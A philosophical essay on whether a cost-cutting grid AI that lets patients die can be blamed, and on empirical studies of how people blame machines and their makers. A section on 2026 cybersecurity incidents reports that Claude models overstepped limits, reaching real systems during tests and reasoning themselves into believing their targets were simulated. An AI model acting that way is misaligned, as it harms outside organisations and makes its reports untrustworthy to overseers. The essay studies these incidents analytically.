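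Lomasky contrasts the gangster with a station wagon that has hit a pedestrian. It makes no sense to say that the car ought not to have done it, because a car can't understand or respond to reasons. It also makes no sense to say this of a man with brain damage who strokes a child's hair and can't grasp that he might frighten the child. The gangster is different because he has some idea of what is good, and he knows that other people are making moral claims on him, which he rejects.

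The original grid machine falls between the car and the gangster. It responds to facts about cost, so an operator could sensibly say that it ought to choose the cheaper of two plans. But Harman would call this the "ought" of rationality, as when we say that a murderer ought to go in by the back door. The machine has no concept of duty, and it doesn't reject moral claims because it never recognises any. An agent that understood the families' complaint and dismissed it would be much more like the gangster, and Lomasky's reply would then be stronger.

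The argument depends heavily on the second premise, which Harman says he is simply assuming. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, he describes how some students don't share that assumption. He asks students to suppose that invulnerable Martians don't care about humans and have "no reason whatsoever" to refrain from harming them. Some students say that it would therefore not be wrong of the Martians to harm people. Others say that it would be wrong, and that they thought he meant only that the Martians had no self-interested reason, since the Martians could hardly lack a moral one.

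Those students have a good reply. Whoever invents a thought experiment can decide what the Martians want, but if reasons don't depend on wants, that doesn't settle what reasons the Martians have. Similarly, stipulating that the machine in the grid case gives the patients' lives no weight leaves open whether those lives were a reason to keep the power on.

### Reasons that don't depend on motives

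The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) contrasts Williams with Immanuel Kant, who held that knowing an act to be right is enough to give someone a reason to do it. Some of Kant's successors, including Christine Korsgaard, accept that agents must be able to reach their reasons by deliberating, but think that sound deliberation could lead every rational agent to morality. On their view, either the grid machine could reason its way to concern for the patients, or it isn't a fully rational agent. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't refute this view, because by "intelligence" he means skill at prediction and planning, but its defenders still have to explain what the machine's reasoning is missing.

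T. M. Scanlon replies to Williams in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Williams accepts that we can call a man cruel or inconsiderate even if nothing in his motives would lead him to act better. Scanlon asks what the man's fault could be, if not a failure to be moved by something he had reason to care about. A man who is cruel to his wife doesn't see her pain as counting against what he is doing. If this is a deficiency in him, her pain seems to be a reason for him, whatever he wants. Scanlon can't be accused of bluffing in Williams's sense, because he doesn't call the man irrational, a word he reserves for people who fail to respond to reasons they recognise.

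If Scanlon is right, people who call the grid machine callous must accept that the patients' lives gave the machine a reason. A follower of Williams could answer that not every deficiency is a failure to see a reason. A tone-deaf person lacks something valuable, but it doesn't follow that they have a reason to go to concerts.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit imagines someone who knows that a future event will cause him agony but, even after ideal deliberation, has no desire to avoid it. The agony also won't interfere with anything else he wants. If all reasons depend on desires, this person has no reason to avoid the agony. Parfit thinks the person obviously does have a reason, and that it comes from what agony is like. If facts can give reasons regardless of desires, then the fact that three people will die could be a reason for the machine.

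The example is powerful, but it concerns a person's own suffering. Showing that one agent has a reason to prevent another's death takes a further argument. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* also points out that appeals to intuitions about particular cases don't convince anyone who doesn't share them. A follower of Williams can say that the man in Parfit's example is very strange and badly off but still has no reason to avoid the agony.

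Anyone who believes in external reasons also has to say which things have them. A landslide, for example, has no reason to stop before it reaches a village. Parfit describes humans as animals that can understand and respond to reasons. If only beings like that have reasons, the original machine may have none, because although it adjusts its plans when costs change, it may not understand anything as a reason for what it does.

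### Could the machine have acted on the reason?

Even if Scanlon and Parfit are right that the machine had a reason to keep the power on, it might still be blameless. A surgeon in 1700 had a reason to wash their hands, since it would have saved lives, but nobody blames them for not doing so, because they couldn't have known. The machine knew the relevant facts but had no way to be motivated by them. If people are to blame only for ignoring reasons that they could have acted on, an external reason doesn't make the machine blameworthy. Bagley likewise says that his puzzle about angry blame would remain even if external reasons existed.

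Whether the machine could have acted differently depends on what "could" means. It was able to keep the power on, and would have done so if cutting it had saved nothing. But it couldn't have kept the power on *for the patients' sake*, because nothing in it responded to their lives. When a human manager says "I couldn't make myself care", we tend not to accept it as an excuse. That may be because we suspect he could have cared if he had tried, which we don't suspect of the machine.

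Scanlon doesn't think that blame requires this ability. In his view, someone who understands that an act will injure people, and judges that this is no reason against it, shows an attitude that justifies blame even if he is incapable of judging otherwise. Hieronymi (2004), in *The Force and Fairness of Blame*, also doubts that it is unfair to blame wrongdoers who can't control their behaviour in the light of moral reasons. Their position is easier to accept when blame is mainly a judgement about someone's attitudes, since a judgement can be accurate whether or not the person could have had different ones. It is harder to accept when blame includes the thought that the person should suffer for what they did.

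Whether the machine's lack of concern exempts it from blame therefore depends on two disputes, one about reasons and one about blame. The table compares the original grid machine with one that protects engineers because its switching could kill them.

| What blame requires | Original machine, if all reasons are internal | Original machine, if it also has external reasons | Machine whose concern for engineers could extend to patients |
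|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference, with no need for a reason | Blame possible | Blame possible | Blame possible |
| A moral reason against the act | No blame | Blame possible | Blame possible |
| A moral reason that the agent could have acted on | No blame | No blame | Blame possible |

"Blame possible" in the table means only that this one obstacle is gone. Someone who thinks blame requires consciousness or a capacity for guilt could still excuse every machine listed.

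Altehenger and colleagues are in the top row because they base blame on a missing desire rather than a neglected reason. The bottom row seems right for resentment if, as Strabbing holds, resentment includes the thought that its target could have done better. The families could then accept everything Parfit says about reasons and still be mistaken to resent the original machine. They wouldn't have to settle the dispute about external reasons before resenting the machine that protects engineers, because that machine could have reached concern for the patients from a concern it already had.

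## Does "it should have cared" criticise the machine or its makers?

A woman who learns that the grid machine gave her mother's life no weight might say, "It should have cared." She could mean any of these things:

- The machine had a reason to protect the patients and ignored it.
- The machine is callous.
- The machine is defective.
- Someone ought to have made the machine care.

Nothing the machine wanted gave it a reason to protect the patients, so whether it ignored a reason depends on whether there are external reasons, which apply to an agent regardless of what it wants. Any of the other three claims could be true even if the machine had no such reason.

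### Criticism without reasons

Although Williams denied that people have reasons unconnected to their motives, he still thought we could criticise people who don't care. In *Internal and external reasons*, he writes that if a man has no motive to do what we think he should, we can sensibly call him inconsiderate, cruel, selfish or imprudent, or say that he and the world would be much nicer if he had the motive.

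Most of the list describes the man himself, and "callous" would fit easily into it. The remark about how much nicer things would be is different, because it only compares the world with a better one, and people who live near a volcano could say something similar about the volcano.

Philippa Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) explains how someone could be wicked without being irrational. Some advice depends on what a person wants. If you tell a traveller to catch a certain train because you think she is going home, you have to take the advice back when you learn that she is going somewhere else. But we don't withdraw moral criticism when we learn that the wrongdoer had no interest in behaving better.

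Many philosophers have taken this difference to show that morality gives everyone reasons, whatever they want. Foot replies that club rules and etiquette also apply to people who don't care about them. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room won't apologise on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him. The rule still applies to him, but he may have no reason to follow it. Foot could find no good argument that moral rules are different. People act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, and an immoral person need not do that. Foot writes that someone who sees no reason to obey moral rules "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency".

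Foot also considers whether such a person *ought to care*. She accepts that saying so is a correct use of the moral "ought", which a society uses to express its demands. But she denies that it gives the person a reason to start caring, and thinks that people who insist it must are trying to give the word "a magic force". She later revised her view of whether moral judgements necessarily supply reasons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) notes. The club example still shows that it can be correct to say someone should do something he has no reason to do.

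This helps the daughter only if moral demands apply to the grid machine at all. The smoking-room rule applies to an indifferent member, but not to a cat that wanders in. The amoral man in Foot's paper understands that his conduct is immoral and takes no notice, whereas the original grid machine doesn't understand that anyone demands anything of it. If moral demands apply only to those who could understand them, the machine didn't violate any, and "villain" is the wrong word for it. "Callous" could still be right, because it describes how little the patients' lives counted in the machine's decision.

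### Toasters, umbrellas and grid controllers

People also say "should" of things that have no motives, as in "a toaster should toast". Judith Jarvis Thomson tries to explain such judgements and moral ones together in *Normativity* (2008). She separates directives, such as "he ought to be kind to his little brother" and "he ought to move his rook", from evaluatives, such as "she is a good tennis player" and "that is a good toaster".

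In a summary quoted by MIT News, the philosopher Richard Holton explains Thomson's account of directives. An umbrella ought to keep you dry because one that didn't would be defective. Holton says the same reasoning applies to everything else, including people, so each ought to act in whatever way keeps it from being defective. If a grid controller that doesn't take account of people's lives is defective, then the grid machine should have taken account of them, even if it had no reason to and didn't understand anyone's complaint.

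Whether something is defective depends on what we are judging it as. Thomson compares "good" with "big". A big mouse is not a big animal, and a good tennis player may be a bad chess player. The grid machine could be an excellent cost-cutter and a terrible grid controller. If its makers were careless, the machine still did exactly what they specified, so it was not defective by that standard. But a city needs a controller that keeps essential services running, and by that standard the machine was defective whoever made it.

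These two standards can conflict. Vossen (2011), in *On Thomson's Normativity*, objects that when they do, Thomson lets the "ought" of a more general kind eliminate the "ought" of a less general kind. A cost-cutting grid controller is one kind of grid controller, so on this account the machine ought to have kept the power on, and its makers' specification has no weight. Vossen would keep both "oughts" and weight them differently. That seems closer to how engineers think, since they still take cost into account when safety matters more. In the clinic case, both approaches give the same answer.

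Gideon Rosen raised another difficulty at a conference on Thomson's book. If a car's ignition system is faulty, then in one sense the warning light ought to be on. In another sense it ought to be off, because the system shouldn't be faulty in the first place. An engineer might similarly say that the grid machine ought to have cut off the clinic, because that was the cheapest plan. The engineer takes the machine's goal as given, while the daughter objects to the machine having that goal at all.

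Calling a machine defective need not be an indirect way of criticising its makers. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, gives the example of an old car that won't start because its parts have worn out. The car is now a poor means of transport, but its designer did nothing wrong, since nobody can design a car that lasts for ever. The grid machine with careful makers is also defective without anyone being at fault.

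Vaesen also argues that these judgements are more than predictions. If you drop a pen and it doesn't fall, you will be surprised, but you won't think it is a bad pen, as you would if it didn't write. Someone who has left their car's lights on overnight can say "it ought to start" while expecting that it won't. Similarly, an engineer who knew that the grid machine would cut off the clinic could still say that it ought not to.

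This shows that we can criticise the machine without criticising its makers, but the criticism need not be moral. We can fault an umbrella for letting in the rain without resenting it. Thomson's account applies to toasters as well as people, so the fact that it applies to the grid machine is no evidence that the machine is a moral agent.

### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda distinguished what ought to be from what someone ought to do. Vaesen applies the distinction to technology, where a sheet of A4 paper ought to measure 210 by 297 millimetres, while an engineer ought to design things in certain ways.

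A statement about what ought to be doesn't by itself imply that anyone has a duty. We can say that children ought not to die in earthquakes without thinking that the earthquake has duties, or that anybody could have saved them. Similarly, it may be true that the city ought to have had a controller that cared about its patients, but to conclude that the makers acted wrongly, we also have to know what they could have done, what they would have had to give up to do it, and whether it was their job.

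The careless makers should have tested their machine properly. The careful makers' machine still should have been different, even though they did everything they should have.

The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the word "should" in a series of blog posts in 2008. One of them, *The Meaning of Right*, treats the word as standing for a fixed set of questions, such as whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and whether they control their own lives. The set is too large for anyone to write down, and it also includes whatever arguments would change a person's mind about what is right.

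Yudkowsky explains this by contrasting two ways to use a word like "sexy". We can use it for whatever a particular person finds attractive, so that its meaning depends on who is judging, or we can fix one standard of attractiveness and apply it to everyone. He thinks "right" works in the second way. If a pill made you want to kill people, killing wouldn't become right, but you would stop doing what was right. If three people find a pie and one insists on having all of it, a fair share is still a third.

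On this view, "the machine should have protected the patients" is true whatever the machine wants. Yudkowsky accepts that no moral argument would move a machine that only wanted to make as many paperclips as possible. Harman thought it would be a mistake to say that his indifferent visitors from space ought not to harm us. The two could agree completely about how such a mind works, so they disagree largely about what "should" and "ought" mean. A fixed meaning for "should" doesn't give the machine a motive or show that it can recognise the families' complaint.

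Yudkowsky also describes how "should" spreads from a good outcome to its causes. If a train is about to hit a child and a switch would stop it, someone should flip the switch. If a string flips the switch, someone should pull the string, and if a button pulls the string, someone should press the button.

We can reason in the same way about the clinic. The patients should live, so the power should stay on, so the machine should choose a plan that keeps it on. To do that, it should value each life at more than about $14,800, so its makers should train it to. "It should have cared" and "they should have made it care" therefore both follow from concern for the patients. But so does "the cable should have held" when a cable snaps. To decide whom or what to criticise, we also need to know whether the cable, the machine or the makers could have shown regard for the patients and failed to.

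### Changing the makers and then the machine

We can test what a criticism is about by keeping the machine and its decision the same while changing who made it and why. If the criticism no longer applies, it depended on the makers. We can then keep the makers and replace the machine to see whether the criticism also depended on the machine.

Suppose the makers wanted the clinic's patients dead and knew that a machine that cared only about cost would cut off the clinic's power that winter. That makes the makers murderers but not the machine, which doesn't want anyone to die and would have kept the power on if that had been cheaper. Someone who finds manipulation arguments convincing may think that the makers' plan excuses the machine from blame, but the machine is exactly as indifferent to the patients as it would be without the plan.

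Now suppose nobody made the machine. A power surge scrambles the memory of an old computer connected to the grid and, by an almost impossible coincidence, leaves it with the grid machine's program. It runs the city's supply unnoticed for a year, then cuts off the clinic. There are no makers to criticise, although someone may have been careless in leaving the computer connected.

It is also hard to call this machine defective, because nobody intended it to do anything. The pen in Vaesen's example ought to write because that is its intended function. If the city discovered the machine and decided to keep it as the grid controller, it would acquire a function, and we could then call it a bad controller. The city would be responsible for that decision.

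We could still call the machine callous, because it predicted the deaths and gave them no weight. A critic could reply that its forecasts aren't really about patients, because on some theories what a state represents depends on how it came about, and these states came about by chance. That objection is plausible in the first second after the surge, but much less so after the machine has spent a year comparing its forecasts with what happened and correcting them.

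Finally, suppose careless makers instead install a thermostat that cuts the clinic's supply whenever the equipment reaches 90°C, and they never check whether the clinic has a backup. It trips on a hot night and three patients die. The thermostat made no forecast and compared no plans, so it didn't ignore a reason and wasn't callous. It isn't defective either, unless it tripped at the wrong temperature. Someone who said it should have cared could only sensibly mean that the makers ought to have installed something better.

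The table compares the cases on the assumption, also used in Altehenger and colleagues' argument, that caring about something means desiring it for its own sake.

| Case | Did it ignore a reason? | Is it callous? | Is it defective? | Are the makers at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful makers | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Careless makers | Disputed | Yes | As a grid controller, but not by its specification | Yes |
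| Malicious makers | Disputed | Yes | As a grid controller, but not for their purpose | Yes, very seriously |
| No makers | Disputed | Yes | No | There are none |
| Thermostat with careless makers | No | No | Not if it trips at the set temperature | Yes |

"Callous" applies to the grid machine whoever made it and doesn't apply to the thermostat, so it is a criticism of the machine. The careless makers' fault is the same whether they install a grid machine or a thermostat. "Defective" depends on both the machine and people, because it means the machine fails to meet a standard set by its makers or users. That doesn't make it a criticism of the makers, just as failing a candidate isn't a criticism of the examiners who set the pass mark.

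The cases also show that we can criticise both the machine and its makers. Suppose a hospital hires a cruel nurse without checking her references. The patients' relatives can call the nurse cruel and the hospital negligent, and neither criticism weakens the other. The same is true of the grid machine and its careless makers.

The relatives might even say that the hospital was negligent partly *because* the nurse was cruel. But a machine's makers can be at fault simply for building something dangerous, as in the thermostat case, whether or not machines can really be callous. Their fault therefore isn't evidence for or against calling the machine callous.

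### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Similar questions came up in 2026 about real AI systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The tests asked the models to break into fictional targets and told them they had no internet access. But the test environments, which a partner organisation had built, were misconfigured, and the models could reach the internet. As is normal in such tests, the models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

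In July, Anthropic said that the incidents it knew of were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing their surroundings as a simulation. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to both poor operational security and problems with the models. The September assessment calls the configuration error the proximate cause but also concludes that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could lead to harm.

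To find out why the models had acted as they did, Anthropic's researchers changed what the models saw and ran them again, much as we have done with the grid case. They were most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. At one point in its record, they added evidence that it was dealing with real systems. The share of runs in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs. When they told it plainly that it was on the public internet, it always abandoned the method it had been about to use, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

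Mythos 5 therefore seems to have had some concern about harming outsiders, but that concern had little effect unless the evidence was unmistakable. The original grid machine, by contrast, would have cut off the clinic however certain the deaths were.

Ignorance can excuse harm, and the model repeatedly wrote that nothing around it was real. But the researchers found reasons to doubt this excuse. When they showed the evidence one piece at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time. When it acknowledged some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took this back in 56% of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this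 to 2% or less when asked why it was going ahead.

We often excuse people for honest mistakes, but we are less forgiving when someone believes whatever lets them carry on. A driver who hears a thump and decides, without looking, that it must have been a branch can't excuse himself by saying that he sincerely believed it. The comparison is fair to the model only if its written reasoning shows what it believed. Anthropic says its July claims about the model's beliefs were too strong, because they were based only on what the model had said. Later tests suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal states, but Anthropic calls this evidence weak.

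The claim that the machine ignored a reason is easier to defend for Mythos 5 than for the grid machine. Mythos 5 once wrote that what it was considering would not be acceptable if the systems were real, and it behaved differently when told plainly that they were. If it had reasoned carefully from that concern, it would probably have stopped, so it seems to have had an internal reason to stop. The same may be true of Claude Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

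The assessment also includes a "should" claim: "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail." Thomson's account fits this sentence well. Anthropic builds Claude to be safe even when other precautions don't work, and the models were defective by that standard. The sentence can be true whether or not it would be fitting to blame the models.

There is also evidence that people could have made Mythos 5 behave better. Anthropic trained two versions, one of them with exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, such as a task that the model could not legitimately complete and was rewarded for giving up. Employees found the version without them more usable, and its test results were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers this a mistake. In later tests of biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 where lower is better, the released version averaged about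 4.1, while a version trained with a wider range of these exercises averaged about 2.8.

This puts Anthropic somewhere between the careful and careless makers. It tested the model and had some evidence that the exercises made models lazy, but it gave up some safety for convenience. Its tests before release didn't reveal how badly the model could behave. The people who misconfigured the test environments made a separate mistake.

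Another incident involved no configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended limits of the test and affected real people and organisations. The tasks may have differed in other ways, but this is good evidence that the model's recklessness didn't depend on the configuration error. People had still created the opportunity by giving the model internet access and turning off its safeguards.

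Better precautions would have prevented the four earlier incidents, even with the same models. Anthropic believes that isolating the test environments from the internet would have been enough. Simmons (2026), in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, reports that outside security experts drew a similar lesson. A better model might also have made a difference. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Stronger controls may be the quickest remedy, but the need for them doesn't show that the models' conduct was acceptable.

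Anthropic's definition of recklessness describes what a model tends to do, and doesn't imply that anyone should resent the model. In ordinary use, calling someone reckless usually also means that they knew about a serious risk and took it without good reason. Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5 was reckless in this sense too. The researchers paused its record at many points and asked it whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to the most harmful part of its plan, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. By the time it carried out that part, it almost never said so. If those answers reflect what it believed, it knew about the risk when it chose the plan and later persuaded itself that there wasn't one.

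## Do people blame machines, and does that excuse the makers?

If the clinic deaths happened in a real city, many residents would probably blame the grid machine. That wouldn't show that the machine deserved blame, but it might change how residents treated the makers and operators, including as jurors.

### From a scavenger hunt to hacked bank accounts

In Kahn, Kanda and colleagues' *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (2012), 40 undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. At the end, Robovie wrongly scored the student's scavenger hunt, which cost the student a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students said Robovie was at least partly to blame. Some accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). IEEE Spectrum's *Study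 Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* adds that the students held Robovie less accountable than they would a human, but more than a machine.

As Time reported, human operators were controlling Robovie from another room. The students who blamed the robot were blaming it for a decision the researchers had made.

Later experiments mostly used written stories, which let researchers change one detail at a time. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, cited in Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people blamed robots more than humans for failing to make the utilitarian choice of sacrificing one person to save several. But people don't always want robots to save as many lives as possible. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in all,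 about rescues after an accident. Participants judged a robot more favourably when it rescued one innocent victim than when it rescued two people who had caused the accident.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 people about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. In some versions Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in some versions heavy rain diluted it so that nobody fell ill. People thought the act about equally wrong whichever kind of agent Jarvis was. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution affected their answers much more than whether anyone was harmed.

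Carro and Lagnado used a story about an AI agent that steals money by hacking bank accounts. They varied who had the idea, and in two versions they swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Roughly 50 to 80 people read each version and rated how much each party was to blame, from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Average blame for the human | Average blame for the AI |
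|---|---|---|
| The human ordered the hack and the AI carried it out | 87 | 47 |
| The human asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 |
| The AI ordered the hack and the human carried it out | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked for money and the human chose to hack | 94 | 25 |

People blamed the AI more than its user when the AI chose the crime, but they blamed a human who made the same choice even more. It made almost no difference whether the AI had also chosen the goal. The grid machine is like the AI in the second row, because its operators asked it to save money and it chose to cut off the clinic. If the pattern holds, most people would blame the machine more than its operators, but less than a human controller who did the same thing.

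### Do people mean moral blame?

Someone who says a machine is to blame may mean only that it caused the harm. Awad, Levine and colleagues raise this possibility about their own experiments on car crashes in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. People might also name the car when they mean the company that built it, which would explain why the car and the company got similar ratings.

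Carro and Lagnado's participants distinguished blame from causation. When a user ordered the hack, participants rated the AI 62 for causing the losses but only 47 for blame. They rated the user 82 for causation and 87 for blame. When the AI chose the hack itself, its blame rating rose to 74. The AI carried out the hack in both cases, so people were also responding to who had made the decision.

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people think a robot "knows" things only in a metaphorical sense. They offered participants weaker descriptions of Jarvis's state of mind, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information". Participants were generally unwilling to use these descriptions for the robot in place of literal knowledge. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) reports a related experiment with 347 people. They blamed an AI system more if they thought it had knowingly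 taken a serious risk, and they were more willing to think this of a more sophisticated system.

These people seem to have meant more than that the machine caused harm, but it is less clear that they meant everything they would mean in blaming a human. Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, asked 282 people about a military raid in which an armed robot fatally wounded a girl. Participants rated whether the robot, its operator and the commanding officer were "morally responsible" and "blameworthy". The correlation between the two ratings was about 0.8 for the officer and the operator but only 0.44 for the robot, so many people must have accepted one description of the robot more readily than the other.

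Dawtry and Callan also asked people whether robots involved in accidents could have emotions or other feelings. People's answers were close to "strongly disagree", yet they still gave the robots some blame. Sparrow's objection that only something that can suffer is open to blame doesn't seem to stop people from blaming robots.

None of these experiments shows that people resent machines in Strawson's sense. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found some evidence that they may not. Participants read about an AI that had done something wrong, such as putting high-status people first for COVID-19 vaccines. Giving the AI a name, a dog and a favourite film made people blame it more, but they didn't like it or trust it any less. That sounds more like the cool disapproval that Altehenger and colleagues defend than like resentment. But the participants were reading about strangers, and the daughter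 of a patient who died at the clinic might feel differently.

### Why common practice isn't enough

Stuart and Kneer accept that their results can't settle whether machines are proper objects of blame. But they say that blame is a social phenomenon, and that the public often decides who is blameworthy. If enough people blame machines, they argue, the practice will eventually gain moral and legal significance.

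Public opinion can decide who gets blamed, but a widespread practice of blaming machines could be a mistake even though it would have real effects. Medieval French courts tried pigs for killing children, and the town of Falaise executed one in 1386. The whole town accepted the procedure, but its acceptance did not make the pig any more able to understand the charges.

The experiments also give specific reasons to distrust people's judgments of blame. In two of Dawtry and Callan's studies, people read about accidents in hospitals, factories and other places. They blamed the device about 0.3 points more on a seven-point scale when it was called an "autonomous robot" instead of a "machine", although the rest of the description was the same. That might be reasonable if they took "autonomous" to mean that the device had made a choice. The judgments of Joo's participants are harder to defend, because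 an AI's fondness for coffee and hiking has nothing to do with whether it is to blame for how it distributes vaccines.

Still, some of the patterns are sensible. People gave more blame to agents that knew about the danger and to agents that chose the harmful plan. Philosophers who defend blaming machines can use these results to show that their view is less strange than critics suppose, but they still have to argue that the conditions people seem to be applying are the right ones.

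### Does the machine take blame away from its makers?

Blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total, as the example of the hospital and the cruel nurse showed. But if people answering a questionnaire must divide 100% of the responsibility, any share they give the machine has to come from someone else. A resident who first gave the grid company 70% and its engineers 30% might give the machine 20% and cut the company to 50%, without thinking the company any less blameworthy.

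Joo's results differed between studies where people divided responsibility among the parties and one where they rated each party separately. In one study, 180 people divided responsibility for wrongs based on real incidents, such as a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas. For each extra point of "mind" they saw in the AI, on a seven-point scale, they gave it about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 points less. In the study with the vaccines, people rated each party separately. The AI with a name and a dog still got more blame, but the company, programmers and government got no less. In a final study of 101 people, Joo again asked for shares adding up to 100%. The company's share fell again, though the effect was small and only just statistically significant. The AI's share was always smaller than the company's.

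Dawtry and Callan also used separate ratings and found no reduction in blame for the humans in charge. People blamed a safety manager equally whether an accident involved a "robot" or a "machine". When a military robot was more sophisticated, blame for the robot rose from 2.95 to 3.53 out of 7, while blame for the officer hardly changed, from 5.03 to 5.02.

Other researchers did find a shift in blame. In Kneer and Stuart's experiment, participants blamed the user of an AI system somewhat less when the system was more sophisticated. Meier, Wylie and Laham (*Who's to Blame?*, 2025) found that when people blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less, whether the agents were humans or machines. They also found that blame depended on which agent had broken a norm, not on which one was human.

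Such a shift may not be an excuse. In Carro and Lagnado's story, the user's blame fell from 87 to 50 when the AI chose the hack, but that user had only asked for money, and someone who didn't order a crime should get less blame for it. To test whether people are using the machine as a scapegoat, researchers have to keep the human's conduct the same and change only the machine.

Carro and Lagnado came close to doing that in their last study. They described the same AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user still asked only for money, but the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, even though participants rated everyone separately. Different people read the two descriptions, so the comparison isn't perfect, but a drop that large is worrying. A company could describe its grid controller as a forecaster, a planner and a switching system, and people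 might blame the human operators less simply because there were more things to blame.

The developers didn't benefit in the same way. In another study's story, a developer either ignored a safety test that had revealed the danger or never ran one. In both cases, people said the developer played a large part in causing the losses. Adding the developer hardly changed their view of the AI, but it made them judge the user less harshly, even when the user had left the AI unsupervised.

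People interviewed for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) also held humans responsible. Some thought the person talking to a badly behaved AI should have shut it down or switched to another one. Others, including people who never used AI, said the programmer was guilty because the programmer was behind anything the technology did.

People can also be less angry at a company without blaming the machine instead. The psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible, apparently because they didn't think the algorithm was prejudiced. If that is right, teaching people that a machine can't have bad motives could make them more lenient towards a careless company, unless they also learn to ask why the company used the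 machine.

So the evidence doesn't support the simple fear that blaming a machine always means blaming its makers less. People often blame developers and safety managers just as much, though they tend to blame users somewhat less. None of this reduces the blame that the careless makers of the grid machine deserve. *Who is responsible?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Dina Babushkina's view that robots have "quasi-responsibilities at best" and don't free humans from blame. It adds that some humans may escape blame more easily than others when a robot is involved.

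### The person nearest the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though the operator had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

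Suppose the city employs a night operator who can override the grid machine. The machine warns the operator four seconds before it cuts off the clinic's power, and the warning appears on a screen with 300 other messages. After the deaths, the company could truthfully say that a human was in the loop, even though the operator had no real chance to intervene.

*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024) reports experiments in which people held humans more responsible for an automated system's mistakes if the system had a manual mode, even when the humans had no time to use it or couldn't have done so. The extra blame seems to come partly from imagining what would have happened if the human had taken over. Yet people preferred systems with a manual mode, even when it made them more expensive and the automatic mode worked better.

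Awad and colleagues studied cars with two drivers, a main driver and a backup who could intervene. Each could be a human or a machine, and a pedestrian always died. When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, whether human or machine. But when both made mistakes, people blamed the human more than the machine. In the first study, of 786 people, the difference was about 17 points out of 100. The machine also got less blame for the same mistake when its partner was human. As the main driver, a machine scored 57 for blame with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup.

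The effect was much smaller in the most realistic study, in which 2,000 people, chosen to represent the US population, read what looked like newspaper reports of a crash. They blamed the human only about 2.6 points more. A gap that small probably wouldn't decide many cases by itself. Awad and colleagues still worry that the public will react too mildly to faults in automated cars and put too little pressure on manufacturers. They point out that before the 1960s, manufacturers largely escaped liability for injuries in crashes because people blamed drivers, and that car design improved only after new laws required it.

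In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Both the car and its backup driver reacted too late. Prosecutors cleared Uber of criminal liability but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault for not watching the road properly, but Uber had designed a job that required someone to watch a machine that usually needed no help, which people are bad at doing.

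The same thing seems to happen in offices. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with about 1,800 participants, on mistakes by two-member teams at a bank. The team might have discriminated against loan applicants, for instance, but participants couldn't tell from the story which member was at fault. They held a human employee more responsible if the other team member was an AI. When participants judged somebody else's team, their rating of the employee's responsibility for a serious mistake rose from 51 to 66 out of 100. They also took more responsibility when they imagined themselves in the job, though the increase in the first study was only 7 points.

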